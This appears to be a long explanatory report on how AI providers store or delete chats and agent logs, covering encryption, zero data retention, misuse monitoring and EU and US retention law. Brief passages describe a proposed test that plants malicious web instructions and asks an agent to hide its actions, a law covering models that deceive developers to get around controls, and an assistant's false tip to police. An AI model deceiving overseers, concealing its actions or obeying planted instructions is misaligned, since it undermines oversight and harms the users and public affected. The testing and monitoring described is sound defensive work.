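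If the tenant had used an assistant at work, her employer might be able to read about the surgery. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, employers can retrieve transcripts of Cowork and Claude Code sessions that staff run on their own machines. Anthropic stores these transcripts for six years unless the employer has set a different period, and does not capture them for sessions under zero data retention.

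An independent custodian would have less of a stake in the outcome, but someone would have to pay it, and it could also be hacked. To avoid relying on any one party, the key could be split through secret sharing. The tenant, the provider and a custodian would each hold one share, and any two shares would recover the key. The provider could not read the log alone, nor could the tenant block a legitimate investigation without help. On 18 August, the key would become unrecoverable once any two of them had destroyed their shares, even if the third had forgotten. However, any two could also agree to read the log without a good reason.

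### Pausing deletion after a complaint

When the landlord complains on 20 June, the key is due to be destroyed in 59 days. A dispute can last longer than that, so the complaint should pause the key's destruction. Microsoft's *Record Retention Policy for AI Governance Artifacts*, which accompanies its software for governing agents, forbids deletion during an active investigation and extends retention until a year after the investigation ends. It also requires a record of who deleted what, and when.

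An extra year is a long time to keep someone's medical details because of a late fee, so the hold should cover as little as possible. If the software uses a separate key for each task, the company can preserve the rent task and let the tenant's other requests from that month expire. If it uses one key for the whole month, the company would have to preserve all of them.

A hold should also preserve the text without showing it to the person who complained. Otherwise the landlord could read about the surgery by disputing a payment. The tenant should be told about the hold and be able to contest it, while an investigator decides which parts of the log are needed for the dispute.

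A hold cannot recover text after the key has been deleted. If the landlord waited until September to complain, the investigator would have only the metadata. Businesses that store nothing have the same problem from the first day. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* warns customers that the setting applies only to later requests, so switching it on after an incident does not recover the text that led to the incident.

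### Safety filters that run before deletion

A provider can check text for misuse before deleting it. While the tenant's request was in memory, a filter could look for threats in the email or signs of fraud in the payment, then save only the result. Anthropic keeps such results even for customers whose text it does not store. A filter that checks each request separately would still miss some misuse. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that individually look like ordinary research but might together reveal a cyberattack.

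Filters are also poor at finding honest mistakes. An email to a landlord and a payment on 15 July both look normal unless you know what the tenant wanted. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. An early check can therefore replace some of the retention providers want for catching misuse, but not the log the tenant needs.

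### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts and responses, may look like a business version of the disappearing chat. As of November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic offer it to approved organisations, mainly those whose own software calls the models through an API, the interface for connecting programs. Consumer plans for ChatGPT and Claude do not qualify. Both companies make exceptions to the promise, and OpenAI lists its own in its guide to data controls for developers.

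| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Text or images it may still keep | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | Flagged content, for up to two years; anything the law requires |
| Agents that the provider hosts | Excluded | Excluded |
| Other excluded features | Stored conversations, files and batch jobs, among others | Files, batch jobs, code execution and a connector to outside tools, among others |
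| Models | OpenAI can exclude a model for specific customers | Claude Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 require 30 days, with some exemptions |

Both companies exclude hosted agents, which store their state. The provider keeps a hosted agent's whole session until the customer deletes it. If the tenant's assistant ran on Anthropic's hosted service, the transcript would mention her surgery and last until the business that built the assistant deleted it. This is nearly the opposite of the compromise, because the private conversation lasts as long as the record of actions, and the business can delete both before anyone complains.

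A customer with zero data retention can also use features the arrangement excludes without noticing, because Anthropic does not block them. If a developer adds code execution to an assistant, for example, Anthropic may keep data from that feature for up to 30 days.

An agent can work under zero data retention if the customer runs the agent's tools. Anthropic's browser and computer-use tools run in the customer's own systems, and any screenshots stay there. According to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, the company does not keep prompts and responses when an eligible business uses Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in a terminal. The customer then has to keep its own log of what the agent does.

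Anthropic retains records from its strongest models so that it can look for misuse spread over many requests. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and responses for at least 30 days and scans them automatically. Eligible businesses can temporarily use the Fable models without retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic intends this exception to cover them until they move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that customers have to opt in separately to using their own storage, using their own encryption keys and having fully automated review.

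OpenAI began testing a similar system with early customers in August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), software looks for patterns across related requests while the text stays on the customer's systems. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a possible problem. The customer investigates using its own records and can choose to share them, for example to appeal.

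By November, OpenAI listed the system among its standard data controls and had reserved the right to move particular customers to stricter terms. Under one version, OpenAI stores encrypted text that its staff can't review unless the law requires it. Under another version, staff may read flagged content, and OpenAI can use this version to investigate or prevent severe risks.

These systems suggest that a provider can look for misuse over time without its staff reading everyone's text. They solve less of the tenant's problem, because most tenants, unlike a bank, cannot run their own storage and investigate their own alerts.

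### A trial with planted mistakes

Researchers could test the compromise without waiting for real accidents. They would give an agent several hundred invented tasks like the tenant's and plant a fault in each, such as a wrong date, an unnecessary disclosure or a malicious instruction on a web page. Investigators who did not know the answers would receive one type of log and try to establish what the agent did, who authorised it and why. With 200 tasks for each type of log, researchers could measure the difference between two success rates to within about eight percentage points.

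Investigators with the encrypted log should do as well as those with the full log until the keys expire. If they do worse, the likely cause is the procedure for obtaining keys. After the keys expire, they should still be able to establish what happened to payments and bookings, and who approved them. If they can't, the designers have left something important out of the metadata. The investigators will probably do badly on emails, and the trial would measure by how much.

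A second team would try to recover the erased text. It would search backups for old keys, guess the content behind the commitments and match the metadata with outside records, such as a landlord's rent book. If it recovered nothing from 300 erased tasks, the true recovery rate would probably be below 1% for attackers with similar skills and access. The team would also try to alter, reorder and remove log entries, and would instruct the agent to hide what it had done.

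The trial should also cover appeals, incidents and software updates. Tetali, an OpenAI engineer, names these among the unsolved challenges for systems of this kind in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Researchers could file a complaint the day before a key expires, have a user contest a hold, and change the log's format halfway through to see whether old entries can still be verified.

They should also ask users what they think the company keeps after the chat disappears. In Cox and colleagues' study, some people took a chatbot's promise not to remember as a promise not to store anything. If most users of the new design believed that nothing remained, the company would have to change how it described the feature, even if the encryption worked.

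## What the law requires companies to delete and to keep

The European Union and the United States require AI companies to delete some records and keep others, and several of these duties can apply to the same conversation. Neither requires companies to make ordinary chats disappear or to log everything that every agent does.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | What they have to do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
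| GDPR, the EU's privacy law | Companies that handle the data of people in the EU | Delete personal data they no longer need, or when someone makes a valid request | No fixed period |
| EU AI Act | Companies that supply or use "high-risk" AI systems | Keep the system's automatic logs | At least six months, from December 2027 at the earliest |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful AI models | Report critical safety incidents | 15 days |
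| New York's RAISE Act | The largest of those developers | Report critical safety incidents | 72 hours, from January 2027 |
| US litigation rules | Anyone who is in a lawsuit or should expect one | Preserve relevant evidence | Until the case is over |
| US securities rules | Brokers | Keep business records, including messages | Three to six years, depending on the record |

### The GDPR's rules on deletion

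The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, and it applies to American companies that offer their services in the EU. Under its data minimisation principle, a company may use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. A second principle, storage limitation, lets the company keep data that identifies people "for no longer than is necessary" (*Data Protection Principles*, a page from Malta's privacy regulator, the IDPC).

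The GDPR does not set a number of days, so how long a company can keep a chat depends on why it has it. If it stores the chat so that the user can reopen it, it can reasonably keep it for as long as the user wants a history. If it keeps a deleted chat only to look for abuse, it has to be able to explain why that takes 30 days or, for Gemini, two months, and a European regulator could demand that explanation.

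Article 25 of the GDPR comes closest to a rule about default settings. By default, companies may process only the personal data that each purpose needs, and this applies to how long they store data as well as how much they collect. A supporter of disappearing chats could argue that someone asking for a recipe needs no archive, so the company should delete the chat unless the user saves it. The company would reply that a searchable history is part of the product. The company probably has the better argument for chats that the user can reopen, but its argument is weaker for copies that the user can't.

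Users can also demand deletion under Article 17, for example when the company no longer needs the data or when they withdraw consent. The company normally has a month to respond. *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists the exceptions, including free expression, public health and research. The two most relevant here let a company keep data when another law requires it, and when someone needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim.

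Both exceptions apply only where keeping the data is necessary. If a family in the EU sued OpenAI over a relative's death, the company could keep that relative's chats for its defence, but the lawsuit would not justify keeping everyone else's chats in case other families sued.

Under Article 18 of the GDPR, a user who needs their data for a legal claim can ask the company to keep data it would otherwise delete. But the GDPR does not protect the data of people who have died, and lets each member country set its own rules for it. The right is therefore of little use to a bereaved parent trying to save a child's chats, who may have to ask a court to order the company to preserve them.

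### The AI Act's rules on logs

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, which fall into two groups. The first is AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. The second is AI intended for purposes listed in Annex III of the law, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who can get a loan.

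Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The records are meant to help people spot risks and monitor how the systems work in use. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. For other high-risk systems, it doesn't specify whether the logs must include what users type.

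Two further articles cover log storage. Article 19 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, and Article 26(6) applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Someone who uses an assistant in their private life is not a deployer, so the law does not require them to keep a log of their own agent.

Providers and deployers must both keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*, which reproduce the two provisions. Each has to keep only the logs under its control. If a shop's agent runs entirely on a supplier's servers and the shop can't obtain the logs, only the supplier has to keep them.

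Six months is the minimum for keeping logs, and a company that chose it without considering the system's purpose could still break the law. Some incidents take longer than that to discover, as Anthropic's January incident did. The law also requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years. Polygraf AI, which sells logging software, warns in its guide *AI Audit Trails* that people often mistake this for the retention period for logs.

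None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. These amendments are in force, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), published on 29 July. Lawmakers delayed the duties partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were late.

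Many systems may be exempt for longer. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the duties apply only once the provider makes significant changes to the system's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

### Whether a consumer assistant has to keep logs

These articles do not yet apply to anyone, so they do not require any company to keep logs for a consumer assistant or agent. From December 2027, whether a company must keep them will depend on what it says its product is for.

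Annex III does not list general assistants, and the list is exhaustive according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). An agent that books dentist appointments or pays the rent is therefore outside it, even though a mistake could cost the user money. Because the list depends on a system's purpose and not on whether it can act, it fits poorly with the argument that agents need logs because of what they can do.

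But under the draft, some of the best-known products could count as high-risk. If a company presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially when they are feasible and foreseeable. Terms of service that ban using the assistant for recruitment would not exclude that use if the company's advertising showed a manager ranking applicants with it.

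The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and notes that many providers advertise them for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. A company could avoid the high-risk label by clearly excluding such uses in all its materials, but it would then have to give up some business customers or sell them a separate product.

Under the draft, an AI tool that tailors someone's CV to a vacancy, or finds and ranks suitable jobs, is not high-risk if only the job seeker uses it. An applicant's agent that ranks 200 vacancies would therefore not need a log, although a recruiter's agent that ranks 200 applicants would.

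Companies can't avoid the label by dividing the work among several agents. If one reads the CVs, another scores them and a third writes the shortlist, the European Commission would treat the three as one system. Having a person approve the result doesn't avoid the label either, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for. A narrow exemption covers minor procedural tasks, such as checking whether a lawyer is on the official register, but not systems that profile people.

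The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. Under the current draft, an ordinary personal assistant can stay outside the logging rules if its maker is careful about how it describes and sells the product.

### Incident reports in California and New York

The California and New York laws focus on what happens after serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's emergency services office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report an incident.

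Neither law sets a retention period for agents' logs or users' chats. An incident report under California's SB 53 must give the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. A developer could write this from an engineer's memory. A log would make the description more reliable, but SB 53 does not require the developer to have one.

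The deadlines don't prevent late discovery either. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that took seven months to notice would still be on time if it reported within the next two weeks. A developer that had deleted its logs might never discover the incident, and so never report it.

SB 53 also covers only a few kinds of events. These include injuries caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases a catastrophic risk. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police almost certainly would not have qualified, and an agent paying someone's rent a month late clearly would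 not.

SB 53 could indirectly lead to better logs. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Each developer decides what to promise in its framework, but if one promised to keep agents' logs for a year and then didn't, the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

SB 53 has one retention rule, which requires a developer that removes sensitive details from a document it must publish to keep the full version for five years. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to keep the results of safety tests until five years after a model was withdrawn, but it didn't cover records of the work agents do for customers either.

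### Google's disappearing staff chats

The best legal precedent for deleting records by default comes from workplace messaging. In 2008, while regulators were examining its planned advertising deal with Yahoo, Google set its employees' chats to "off the record" by default. Later, Google Chat deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless someone turned history on.

In the United States, anyone who expects a lawsuit has to take reasonable steps to preserve relevant evidence. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Google in August 2020 over Google's app store. Google told several hundred employees to preserve relevant material, but kept automatically deleting their chats and let each employee decide which ones to save.

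Judge James Donato ruled in March 2023 that this was inadequate. Google could have preserved everyone's chats once the litigation began, and had not shown that doing so would be too expensive or difficult. It had also not checked whether employees were saving the chats they should, and some employees had asked colleagues to turn chat history off before discussing sensitive subjects. Donato concluded that Google had intended to keep the chats from being used as evidence.

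The judge in Epic v. Google ordered Google to pay the other side's legal costs in the dispute over lost chat messages, and later told the jury it could assume that those messages would have hurt Google's case. The jury found for Epic in December 2023. Nobody can tell how much the missing chats affected the verdict, because the jurors also heard weeks of other evidence.

The same practice came up in two cases called *United States v. Google*. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search. He declined to punish Google for failing to preserve chats because a penalty would not have changed the outcome, but he warned that a company that leaves preservation to its employees does so "at its own peril". In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled against Google over advertising technology. She thought Google's "systemic disregard" of the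 rules on evidence might well deserve a penalty, but she did not need to impose one because Google had already lost.

In 2023, Google began saving staff chats by default and stopped letting employees under a legal hold turn the history off. Google could have done this all along, which made its earlier system harder to defend.

### What regulators expect of business messages

In January 2024, the US Justice Department and the FTC announced that their preservation letters and demands for documents would refer explicitly to collaboration tools and disappearing messages, so that no company could claim to have thought these were exempt. The Justice Department warned that failing to hand over such messages could lead to obstruction of justice charges. The agencies were spelling out an existing duty and did not ban disappearing messages.

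Financial firms have a stricter duty, because they must keep business communications whether or not anyone is suing them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, has fined dozens of firms whose staff discussed business on personal phones and messaging apps that the firms did not record. Polygraf AI lists four rounds of penalties:

| Date | Firms | Combined penalties |
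|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 16 | $1.1 billion |
| August 2023 | 11 | $289 million |
| February 2024 | 16 | $81 million |
| August 2024 | 26 | $390 million |

The penalties total almost $1.9 billion. The SEC did not need to prove that any of the missing messages concealed fraud, because failing to keep them was itself the offence. In the February 2024 round, a firm that reported itself paid $1.25 million, while firms that did not paid between $8 million and $16.5 million.

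These rules do not mention AI, but they cover records by subject, regardless of what software produced them. If a broker's AI agent emails a client about a trade, the broker must treat the email just as if a person had written it. FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, said in its 2026 report that firms may need to track what autonomous agents do.

### How far the workplace precedent applies

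Google lost because it let evidence disappear after it had a duty to preserve it. The rulings do not make deletion itself wrong. In 2005, in a case about the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, the US Supreme Court accepted that companies commonly have policies for destroying documents, partly to keep information from others, and that following a valid policy is not ordinarily wrongful.

A person who asks a chatbot about a rash has no duty to keep the conversation, because there is no lawsuit to prepare for. Even Google's employees could lawfully let most of their chats disappear if the messages had nothing to do with a case. The precedent is therefore a weak argument against deleting private users' chats by default, although an individual who expects to be sued must stop deleting relevant chats, just as a company must.

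It applies much more directly to AI at work. An employee who asks an assistant how to respond to a competitor creates much the same kind of record as a message to a colleague. If the employer is already in an antitrust case, it should suspend deletion for that employee's AI chats as well as their emails. A business would be repeating Google's mistake if it gave its staff an assistant that deletes chats after 24 hours by default and left them to decide what to save.

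The rulings also affect product design, because deleting by default is defensible only if someone can quickly turn deletion off for the people whose records must be kept, and check that it stays off. Any company that sells disappearing chats to businesses needs to build that control. Consumer products need it less, although a court may order the provider to stop deleting its users' chats, as one did in the New York Times case.

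### A person's health question

Suppose a woman in Lyon asks an assistant whether a lump in her breast could be cancer. The GDPR gives health data extra protection, so the company needs a specific legal ground for using it, such as her explicit consent. The company must delete its copy once it no longer needs the data, and must normally delete it sooner if she asks.

The AI Act does not require the company to log the conversation if the product is an ordinary assistant. If the company sold it as a tool for diagnosing cancer, it could count as a medical device, and the logging rules might then apply from August 2028. The woman has no duty to keep anything herself, but if she later sued her doctor for missing the cancer, she would have to be careful about deleting a chat that showed when she first noticed the lump.

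In the United States she would have fewer rights. No federal law gives people a general right to have a company delete their personal data, and the federal medical privacy law covers hospitals and insurers but usually not a chatbot that someone chooses to use on their own. California gives residents a right to deletion, with exceptions including those for security and legal duties.

Deleting this conversation by default would therefore be lawful in both places. In Europe, it would also help the company show that it was not keeping health data longer than necessary.

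### A bank's agent

Suppose she applies for a mortgage, and her bank's agent explains the form, collects her payslips and calculates a credit score. Calculating the score is high-risk because it helps decide whether someone can borrow. Explaining the form is not high-risk, and neither is telling her how an answer might affect her chances, provided the tool doing so plays no part in the assessment.

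Her bank has combined these tasks in one agent, so it needs logs. But when a credit-scoring system also has other purposes, the European Commission would check compliance only for the high-risk one. That gives the bank a good reason to separate the records. It could keep the inputs to the score, the result and the agent's actions, and delete the part of the conversation where she asked what a fixed rate was.

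Small differences in the product change whether the rule applies. A mortgage clearly falls under it, but the Commission's draft does not count loans for holidays or credit for trading shares as essential services. The rule also excludes agents that assess only companies and agents whose main purpose is to detect fraud.

The AI Act separately requires financial institutions to keep their logs with the documents that financial law already makes them keep, so the retention period will often come from financial law and be much longer than six months. For example, EU investment firms have to keep recordings and messages about clients' orders for five years, or seven if a regulator asks. If the woman demanded that the bank erase the record of her credit score, it could refuse for as long as such a rule required it to keep that record.

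### A recruiter's agent

A recruitment agency might ask an AI agent to search professional websites and the agency's own database for accountants with five years' experience, then produce a shortlist. The European Commission gives a nearly identical example of a high-risk system. The agency must retain the logs it controls and tell the candidates that it is using AI to help make decisions about them.

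A business that adapts a general assistant for a high-risk purpose can legally become the provider, which means it must also design the logging. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with an Italian bank's software and compliance staff on a recruitment system built on another company's model. They found that the business building the system is responsible for complying with the law but may not be able to get the technical information it needs from the model's maker.

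If the agency rejects a candidate on 10 January 2028 and keeps its logs for only the legal minimum of six months, it can delete them on 10 July. A candidate who learned in September that the agent had marked down everyone with a career break would be too late to obtain them. The agency would also have lost its best evidence against a mistaken accusation. The longest time a candidate has to bring a discrimination claim would be a better guide to how long to keep the logs.

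A candidate might also ask the agency in March to erase everything. The agency could keep what the AI Act requires and what it needs to defend itself, but it would struggle to justify keeping a copy of the candidate's holiday photos that the agent found during its search. The recruiter's private conversation with the same assistant about a headache is even easier to separate and doesn't belong in the log.

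### Legal questions that remain open

The GDPR and the AI Act each make an exception for the other. The GDPR's right to erasure does not apply when another law requires a company to keep the data, while the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies "unless provided otherwise", in particular by data protection law. The sensible reading is that a company has to keep the log but leave out personal details it doesn't need. Nobody can be sure which details those are until a court or regulator decides.

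That depends on what Article 12 means by an event. If "the agent rejected candidate 41" is enough, a company can delete the conversation and keep a short log. If the log has to show why, the company may also have to keep the recruiter's instructions and the text of the CV. The Omnibus requires the Commission to produce guidelines on this part of the law, and technical standards should help too. But according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on how companies manage quality, was ready in October 2026.

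It is also unclear when an existing product becomes subject to the rules. A recruitment agent that goes on sale in November 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly. Its maker might replace the underlying model every few months, connect the agent to new websites and rewrite its instructions. Replacing the model looks like a significant change, but adding a website may not be. If courts decided that few changes were significant, some agents could operate for years without being required to keep logs.

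In the United States, the hardest case may be a chat that no server ever stores. The duty to preserve evidence normally covers existing records and does not require a company to create new ones. But in 2007 a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a file-sharing search site, to start preserving data about its users' requests that its servers had held only briefly in working memory. The court reasoned that data held in working memory, even briefly, counted as stored information.

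A family suing Meta could try the same argument about Incognito Chat. Meta would have a stronger reply than TorrentSpy did, because it says it designed the system so that it can't read the conversations, and preserving them would mean rebuilding the product. A judge would then have to decide whether a company that expects lawsuits over its chatbot's answers may choose a design that keeps no record of those answers.
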